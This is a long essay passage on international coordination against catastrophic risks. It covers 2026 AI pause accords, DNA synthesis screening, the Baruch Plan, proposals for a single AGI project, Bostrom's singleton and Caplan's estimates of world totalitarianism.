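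Each part of the plan has a different obstacle. Evaluators can expose a breach but cannot punish it. Competition law may prevent rival companies from agreeing to slow down, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei suggested limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. He also acknowledged that authoritarian governments might secretly break an agreement, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

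Other major developers supported his call to slow frontier development, but policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Treasury Secretary Bessent objected that China would not pause. If this is a prisoner's dilemma, his objection is a good reason not to pause alone, but also to look for an agreement that both sides could check.

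On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that they promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

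The accord might make each company more careful, but it mostly relies on each to supervise itself. No company has to stop because another objects, and a company that chooses to wait has no guarantee that its rivals must wait too. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies set when they met administration officials on 3 December. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

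The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September, along with a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent later said the two sides also planned to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

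Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which quotes both, mentions no inspections or penalties. A channel for reporting incidents could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, as a hotline can in a nuclear crisis, but neither government has to slow its development of AI.

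On 30 November the heads of two leading companies went further. Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research projects continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic can therefore end them at any time.

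On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that pausing some of its work in September had carried a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that the company will publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. Rivals could then see part of what OpenAI is doing, but they have not promised to do the same.

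Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread even without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that other companies become much more interested in adopting a particular safety practice when new Anthropic employees tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this can help but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also argues that the company encourages others to race by racing to build advanced AI itself.

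As of early December, none of these letters, accords and dialogues legally binds a company or government to slow down. Amodei concludes that self-regulation is insufficient, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants a US law under which regulators could block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. The law would also impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help develop its successor, except for safety work. Such a law could make several companies' most dangerous decisions depend on one regulator. It is still a proposal, and it would not bind developers in China.

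## Putting a dangerous capability in fewer hands

Members of the apocalyptic residual won't keep an agreement, but states can agree to limit what anyone within their borders is able to do.

One lax state can undo this effort. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a country of ten million has about ten such people, and others could move there. If a single pathogen release could kill billions, a state that refused to control its citizens closely, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom compares such a state, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that harbours pirates and terrorists.

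### Licences and background checks

Governments already decide who may handle some dangerous materials. In the United States, laboratories must register with the government to work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the FBI assesses everyone who will have access to them. Bostrom suggests more background checks in certain kinds of laboratory, licences for amateur genetic engineers and better tracking of key materials and equipment.

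Checks like these could greatly reduce the risk while a technique is still hard to use. In the earlier example of 180,000 experts, there was about a 16 per cent chance that at least one would be willing to use a biological weapon. If checks kept out nine in ten willing people, that chance would fall to about 2 per cent. But if the technique became easy enough for all 8,000 people in the residual to use, equally good checks on the whole world would still let 800 of them through.

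A person can also pass every check and still be dangerous. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people the government had trusted with anthrax.

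### DNA synthesis as a service

Biologists often need DNA with a particular sequence, which they can order from a company or make themselves on a benchtop machine. Bostrom proposes having a small number of closely monitored providers supply DNA as a service, rather than letting anyone buy a machine. Researchers could still get the DNA they need, but a provider would have to approve each order. Governments would need to watch only a few companies instead of thousands of laboratories.

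Many companies that make DNA already screen orders. Gammack's *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes the procedure from the point of view of one that does. The provider checks whether the order contains sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If it does, the provider looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Many providers follow a common protocol, but nobody forces them to. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that screen. An AI company that considers slowing down alone faces the same difficulty. Gammack wants the government to make screening compulsory. Companies that already screen would gain from a law that imposed the same expense and delays on their competitors, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

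The United States has made partial progress. In 2024 the White House made federal funding for life sciences research conditional on scientists buying synthetic DNA, and machines for making it, only from providers that follow its screening framework. In May 2025 an executive order told agencies to revise or replace these rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027.

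NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that, under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The old framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves, but NIST will now test them with simulated attacks. New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be barred from further funding for up to five years, and the breach can count against the whole institution.

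The requirement for benchtop machines is close to Bostrom's proposal, because a laboratory may own a machine but can't decide alone what to make with it.

The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also sell to customers it does cover may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reservations from several American specialists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the policy but considers parts of it vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that it applies only in the United States, and that people can create dangerous pathogens without ordering DNA. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have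 enough money for the work.

Congress could extend the rules to every supplier. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to do this (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026). A second bill is before the House of Representatives, but in mid-November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two bills and pass them.

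Even successful screening would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. The targets are for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and caught nine in ten dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would still succeed 28 per cent of the time. This is presumably why Monrad and colleagues also want to keep it uncertain which suppliers might let an order through. Reporting matters for the same reason, since an attacker whose failed attempt comes to the FBI's attention may not get to try again.

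Suppliers abroad raise the problem of the lax state again. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. The condition would give a foreign company a reason to screen if it wants American business, but not if it sells only at home. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own rules. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would add new biosecurity safeguards, but in mid-2026 it still had to go through formal scrutiny in Parliament and Council, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*.

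### The High-tech Panopticon

If a weapon needed only common materials, as in "easy nukes", nobody could control access to it. States would then have to notice anyone preparing an attack and stop them in time. Bostrom illustrates what this might require with a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time.

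Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI analyses them for suspicious hand movements, nearby objects and other signs. If something looks wrong, the AI sends the recording to a monitoring station, where an officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, dispatch a drone or call the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces unless an investigation needs them. Both AI and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

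Bostrom calculates that if the system cost a hypothetical 140 US dollars or so per person per year, it could monitor everyone on Earth for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be roughly 1.15 trillion dollars a year. He thinks the system would probably save money overall at that price, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

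The reason for such an extreme measure is that ordinary policing lets some attempts succeed. Suppose 8,000 people each try once to release a pathogen that could devastate civilisation. If the police stop 99 per cent of them, 80 succeed. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That may well be true, but the number would have to be extremely small. Even with only 80 attackers, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 8,000 to have the same chance of stopping them all.

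No surveillance system is likely to be this reliable. An attacker's preparations might look like ordinary laboratory work or cooking. More sensitive software would detect more attackers but also flag more innocent people. If it wrongly flagged each person only once every 10,000 days, officers would still have to deal with about 820,000 false alarms a day.

Bostrom expects people to accept harsh measures after a few attacks. In "easy nukes", he thinks the destruction of several great cities would create strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned. But there might be no earlier attacks to serve as a warning. A scientific journal could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. Governments might have days or hours to respond,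 while the Panopticon would take many years to build.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. This would still create much of the danger, because a future government could switch it on for its own purposes. He discusses safeguards against this but accepts that the risk of totalitarianism might remain. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises the idea but acknowledges that Bostrom offers a reason for it rather than a final verdict.

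Surveillance would do much less about dangerous governments. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. A state that could watch everyone might be even better at preparing for war.

### An international owner for atomic energy

In 1946 the United States proposed that no government should have atomic weapons. Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee on the subject, and David Lilienthal led its board of consultants. The State Department published their report in March. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, did the most to shape it.

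The consultants first considered a treaty under which states would promise not to build bombs and accept inspections. They concluded that this would fail if governments could keep developing atomic energy themselves. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge how a government intended to use it. Each government would suspect the others and want to be ready in case one broke the treaty.

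They instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would itself carry out every dangerous activity. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, own the plants that enriched uranium or produced plutonium, and do its own research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could get licences for safer work, such as using small reactors for research or radioactive materials in medicine.

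International ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise because it would change what counted as cheating. Under an ordinary treaty, an inspector who finds a national uranium mine has to find out where the uranium goes. If only the international authority may mine uranium, the national mine is itself a violation. The consultants intended this change to raise the chance of discovery.

The authority's plants would still be on some country's soil, and that country could seize them. The consultants therefore wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those within its borders. A seizure would also be obvious, and other countries would have time to respond before the state could build many bombs. The report did not specify how they should punish the seizure.

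President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the scheme but added penalties. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that punishment should be certain for any state that made or kept a bomb illegally, seized the authority's property or interfered with its work. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a state that had broken the agreement. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

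Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations by its own citizens, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have given up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

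The American plan looked just as one-sided to the Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory to foreign inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. The authority would also have controlled an important part of the Soviet economy. Most members of the United Nations were friendlier to the United States, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted. The United States also weakened its case by testing two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations.

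In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet participation to work, so the vote achieved nothing. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Baruch's insistence on punishment may have done more harm than good. Acheson later wrote that it added nothing to the treaty and was almost certain to put the Soviet government off. If a great power seized the authority's plants, the others could stop it only by threatening or fighting a war, and they could do that with or without a vote in the Security Council. But a milder plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been unwilling to accept any arrangement that left the Soviet Union without one. Most of the scientists who had built the American bomb favoured proposals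 such as Baruch's, Bostrom notes, but by then they had little say.

The order of the steps would have been hard to settle even with more goodwill, because at some point one side had to give up an advantage before it could be sure the other would do the same. The Americans did envisage stages, and small ones would have reduced what each side risked at any one time. But stages help less with knowledge, since a country can't take back a design once it has shared it.

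### Two keys to one weapon

States have occasionally shared control of nuclear weapons on a smaller scale. Around 1960 Britain hosted 60 American Thor missiles, each of which needed two keys to launch. A British officer held one and an American officer held the other, so neither government could fire the missiles alone. If each government had a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly deciding to launch, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of both making the mistake in the same year would be 0.01 per cent. In a real crisis they would probably have seen the same warnings and shared some of the same fears, so the true chance would have been higher.

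But the United States had thousands of other nuclear weapons that it could use alone, and Britain had its own bombers. The two keys made the Thor missiles safer without reducing the number of states that could start a nuclear war. Pooled control reduces that number only if the parties give up whatever they could use separately, as the Atomic Development Authority would have required.

In the 1960s the United States proposed a NATO fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries. One aim was to give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions so that it would not want a bomb of its own. The allies never agreed on the plan and abandoned it. Had it worked, it would have stopped the number of nuclear states from growing rather than reduced it.

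Joint projects also create more opportunities for theft. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together through a company called Urenco. None of them used the project to build weapons, but in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of its Dutch subcontractors, took its centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they helped him produce the material for a bomb.

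### A single project for advanced AI

Several writers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development, but companies could still make AI for narrow purposes. The consortium would focus on safety, guard its work closely and share the benefits fairly among its members.

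Like the Atomic Development Authority, MAGIC would make violations easier to recognise, since any very large training run outside the consortium would be illegal whatever its purpose. Advanced chips could be the point of control, as uranium was in the 1946 plan, because very few companies can make them and training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of them. But researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same results with less computing power, so any fixed limit would gradually become too lenient. A stolen model would also be harder to contain than a seized plutonium plant. A state that seized a plant would still have to build bombs, and everyone would know about the seizure, whereas a thief could copy a finished model unnoticed and use it at once.

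Hausenloy and his co-authors do not try to show that governments would accept the ban or explain which laws would enforce it, the questions on which the Baruch Plan failed. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a later proposal by Miotti and other co-authors, places a joint laboratory within a larger treaty system. They would first prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for 20 years, and an international commission would oversee limits on AI development. The agreement could therefore still do some good without the laboratory.

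MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) use a more commercial model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a worldwide system of communications satellites. Satellites were valuable to businesses as well as governments, and the United States was well ahead in the technology. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that AGI would be more like Intelsat than like the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because its main uses would be commercial. They see Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great strategic importance, and that the leading country can gain by including others.

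Intelsat weighted votes by investment. At first the American member had 61 per cent, enough for an ordinary majority alone, but important decisions required at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member held. The United States therefore needed the support of members with about a third of the remaining votes, and the other members could not make important decisions without the United States. A permanent agreement in 1973 limited any one member to 40 per cent of the vote.

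If an AI project adopted the original rule, neither the United States nor its partners could decide alone to train a much more powerful model. But the rule would protect them only if the project stopped by default and members had to vote to continue. If the project continued by default, the United States could use the same rule to block a decision to stop. Baruch tried to remove the veto over punishment because it would similarly have let one state block the response to a danger.

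Intelsat also shows the limits of a club. Its members agreed not to set up rival systems that would do it significant economic harm, but this did not bind outsiders. The Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and helped found a competitor, Intersputnik. A second satellite system endangered nobody, but a rival AGI project could be dangerous because it might lead to a race.

### Should the West have only one project?

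A smaller step would be to merge the leading efforts in the United States, perhaps along with those of its allies. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to develop AGI on the model of the Manhattan Project. Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea the following month in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* and found the balance of arguments very unclear.

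The proposals differ in whom they would include and what they could prevent.

| Proposal | Members | Decisions | Enforcement | Effect on racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All major powers | No veto over punishment | International ownership, inspection and sanctions | Would have ended the race if the Soviet Union had joined |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Shared among members | Members ban all other advanced AI development | Ends the race if every capable state joins |
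| Intelsat model | The United States and partners, with room for more | Votes weighted by investment | Members agree to limit rival projects | Ends it among members |
| One Western project | The United States, perhaps with allies | Probably led by the US government | National law | Ends it among Western companies, but may intensify it with China |

A merger would stop Western companies from cutting corners to beat each other. It could also lengthen the West's lead over China by combining researchers and chips, which would leave more time for safety work. But a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic, and without competitors it might have less reason to move quickly. It could also alarm the Chinese government into making a much greater effort of its own.

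In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, much depends on that response. In the earlier example, a race led by teams with capabilities of 2.0 and 1.9 had a 90 per cent chance of disaster. Suppose those two teams are Western and a Chinese team has a capability of 1.5. If the Western teams merge and keep a capability of 2.0, their lead grows to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50 per cent. If China then combines its companies and reaches 1.8, the risk rises to 80 per cent. Merging would help even less if the two Western teams minded losing to each other less than losing to China, because they would have cut fewer corners before merging.

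China might also try to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it seemed likely to give the rival lasting dominance. A single enormous project would be hard to hide and an obvious target. They think the threat of sabotage could discourage states from seeking such dominance, much as the threat of retaliation discourages a nuclear attack. Deterrence would require each side to know what the other was doing and to judge correctly when it had gone too far, and a mistake could start a conflict.

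One project would have fewer buildings and people to protect from theft than several companies would, and the government could give it military-grade security. But it would also attract more determined spies, and a single theft could expose everything it had. Governments could help separate companies improve their security without merging them, so security alone is not a strong reason for having only one project.

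Regulation could provide some of the other benefits of a merger. A government could require every developer to meet the same safety standards, or to get permission before training a more powerful model. Companies would still compete, but none could gain an advantage by taking the most dangerous shortcuts. If the regulator made a mistake, the companies might notice it and object. A single merged project would have no outside experts with comparable systems to correct its staff.

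Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single Western project, mainly because it would concentrate so much power in the hands of whoever controlled it.

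## A single authority over all actors

A single Western AI project would still have a rival in China. Ending every such rivalry would require an authority that no state, company or group could escape or overthrow. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it effectively controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. The United Nations falls far short of this because it cannot tax anyone and its strongest members can veto action against themselves. Even a world government would not qualify if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

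A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons. So would a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten, or a human mind copied to a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. The machine might only keep the peace, so that people hardly noticed it in daily life. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom adds that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory be a singleton too.

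A singleton can exist without a ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those cultures and their values together as one agency. A moral code might also spread until everyone followed it. If the code requires followers to treat one another better than they treat outsiders, outsiders gain by joining once enough people follow it and can tell who else does. Countries similarly gained by joining the Montreal Protocol once most of their trading partners had.

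The quality of decisions would differ greatly between these forms. In the earlier model of five well-meaning actors, one actor deciding for all took a harmful step 16 per cent of the time, while a majority vote led to one 3 per cent of the time. A dictator and an elected council would each be a single authority, but the council might make far fewer honest mistakes.

### What a singleton could prevent

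According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when nobody fights. It could stop one state or small group from using a decisive technological lead against everyone else. Bostrom also gives two examples further in the future. One is a race to colonise space, modelled by the economist Robin Hanson, that uses up the resources everyone wanted. The other is that evolution might lead to a terrible outcome for humanity, for example if competition rewarded those who gave up everything except what helped them multiply. A singleton could change the rules so that other ways of life survived.

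A singleton can solve such problems by definition, but it remains to be shown that people could build one. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Singleton*, a reader objects that a world government would have the same internal problems as present governments, and that wars between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups. Civil wars can be as bloody as wars between states. The Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864 killed an estimated 20 million people or more within the Chinese empire.

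A government may also have an ability and fail to use it well. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes this point about surveillance, which helps against a deadly pathogen only if the government uses it to stop the attack and does no greater harm afterwards. Many governments could easily stop subsidising fossil fuels within their own borders, but do not.

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, makes a more detailed case. Its "world system of governance" is a set of institutions that greatly reduces the risk of war between states, settles disputes with an authority people accept as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier. It could be a world state or a close union of sovereign states. The union might not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because its members might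 be able to leave.

A single authority would lower the risk of war between great powers. Jebari and Adler think only such a war is likely to involve enough weapons to threaten extinction. They doubt that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would, given their present arsenals. Great powers also take risks when they compete without fighting. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox.

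Greater trust would help with dangers that nobody intends. Carl Sagan argued that without strong global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids would make the world less safe, because anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Governments might also spend less on their armed forces, which cost 2.4 trillion dollars worldwide in 2023, although they might not spend the savings on safety.

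The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unity would reduce the risk by much. He reasons that a government protects humanity mainly for the sake of its own citizens. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a world government would have a little over twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the US government has. It would have only about six times as much reason as the government of China, which has 17 per cent. Thorstad thinks these differences are too small to reassure anyone who considers the risk high.

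Jebari and Adler answer that a world system would change the situation governments are in, whatever they care about. This reply works well when the problem is rivalry. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, both states built the weapon although both would have been better off if neither had, and making each care more about its citizens would not have helped. The reply is weaker for supervolcanoes, because a government that cares enough can do much of the research alone.

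However, Jebari and Adler do not estimate how far the risk would fall. They define their system partly by its success in preventing war, so some of the reduction follows from the definition. They also consider only extinction, so a world tyranny in which everyone survived would not count against their conclusion.

### How the world might unite

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, which now belong to regional alliances and international organisations. He expects better surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to form, and encryption to make some kinds harder.

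One route to a single authority is gradual integration. In 1951 six countries agreed to pool their coal and steel, both needed for war, in a community that later became the European Union. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, said this would make war between France and Germany "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Jebari and Adler note that world trade grew from about 25 per cent of global GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022. If trade makes war costly and creates a demand for common rules, they expect a world system within a few centuries.

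But other trends go the opposite way. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because colonies became independent. Britain left the European Union in 2020, which shows that even deep integration can be reversed.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further than Bostrom in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), a paper that Jebari and Adler summarise. Wendt thinks that people want recognition as well as safety, and sometimes sacrifice their safety to get it. A group that others treat as inferior will struggle against them, and suppressing that struggle takes a lot of resources. The dominant group isn't satisfied either, because respect from people it looks down on means little to it. Relations between groups are therefore stable only when the groups recognise each other.

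As states come to recognise one another, they stop trying to destroy each other and fight for smaller aims. A few aggressive states can still threaten the rest, so the others join together for protection. But any state can still leave this arrangement and withdraw its recognition, and Wendt concludes that people will not feel secure until a world state can prevent this. He guesses that a world state will take about 200 years to emerge, with setbacks.

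Vaughn Shannon, another political scientist, objected in 2005 that this leaves leaders no real choice, even though Wendt was famous for arguing that international anarchy is "what states make of it". The desire for recognition can also break states apart. Many of the 142 countries that have joined the United Nations since 1945 exist because people refused to let an empire speak for them, and many more groups could try to secede from a world state. Wendt's mechanism is therefore plausible but does not clearly lead to unity.

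John Mearsheimer, who thinks states compete for power because nobody else can protect them, doubts that a world state could form by any route. He argues that states that value their independence won't submit to institutions that more powerful states use for their own ends, and that no state can conquer the world because oceans make it too hard to project military power. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less important than it was for the British Empire. They leave his argument about institutions to other scholars.

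Even if Wendt is right and a world state arrives in 200 years, a catastrophe could come first. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. At that rate, the chance over 200 years would be about 31 per cent.

A catastrophe short of extinction could speed up the move towards a single authority. The League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war, and Bostrom thinks a war with weapons of mass destruction might persuade people to accept much stronger institutions. But frightened people may design them badly. *Singleton* reports an impression, from an informal look at history, that governments are especially likely to get worse after a violent or dramatic transition.

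The remaining route is a technological lead, which a state or company far ahead in AI or some other powerful technology could use to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be dangerous while opponents are still strong. In the late 1940s Bertrand Russell argued that, while only the United States had the bomb, the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic weapons. If the threat had failed, it might have led to nuclear war.

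Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of a devastating war, and that an attempt to unite it by force has a 10 per cent chance of causing one immediately. Even if success removed the danger completely, it would take about 53 years for the attempt to prevent as much risk as it created. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can sometimes be dangerous too.

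### All the eggs in one basket

Any government can turn bad, but if a singleton does, the whole of civilisation is affected. Suppose ten equally large countries each have a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny, independently of one another. There is a 40 per cent chance that at least one does, but almost no chance that all ten do. If a single world state has the same 5 per cent chance, the average share of humanity living under tyranny is still 5 per cent, but there is now a 5 per cent chance that no free country is left.

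Free countries help to end tyranny elsewhere. Bostrom lists several ways this happens. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors. Other states may invade it, its people may leave, inventions from abroad may reach it anyway, and its reformers can imitate more successful societies. A reader of the economist Bryan Caplan's posts at Econlib (2005) asked how people under a world government would find an example of anything better.

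*Singleton* asks whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France across the Channel, and whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had been unable to leave. Neither question can be tested, but in 1989 tens of thousands of East Germans escaped through Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the Berlin Wall opened within months.

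The legal scholar Ilya Somin's central argument in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government could not leave it, or "vote with their feet". He also expects voters to know even less about a world government than they know about national ones. This objection seems weaker. In a large democracy, one vote among tens of millions already has almost no chance of deciding an election, so a world government would only slightly reduce those voters' incentive to be well informed.

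Being able to leave a country protects people less than it may seem to, since only about one person in 27 lives outside the country of their birth. But even when most people stay, a government has a reason to treat doctors and engineers better if they can leave.

### Caplan's estimates

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan tried to estimate how likely it is that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes his estimates in full.

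| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Genetic screening matters, presumably because a government that controlled it could favour obedient children. But the number of countries makes by far the largest difference. A totalitarian world government is 250 times as likely in a world that unites as in one where the number of countries does not fall.

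If the only possibilities were that the number of countries never fell or that it fell to one, Caplan's figures, including his overall estimate of 5 per cent, would imply that he sees about a 20 per cent chance of unification within a thousand years. Allowing for cases in between would change this result, but his overall estimate clearly depends on how likely the world is to unite.

Caplan's 25 per cent figure covers both voluntary union and conquest by a totalitarian state, so the risk from uniting voluntarily could be much lower. Suppose one in five unifications happened through such a conquest, and the conqueror's rule always lasted. Conquest would then account for 20 of the 25 percentage points, and the chance of lasting tyranny after a peaceful union would be only about 6 per cent. Caplan calls his numbers a guess and doesn't give separate estimates for the two cases.

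In a 2008 post at Econlib, he quotes a warning from the chapter that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the rationale for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. More broadly, he thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. Countries that did nothing special about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while some that took extreme measures against it suffered famine. He adds that he has never lost sleep over the danger.

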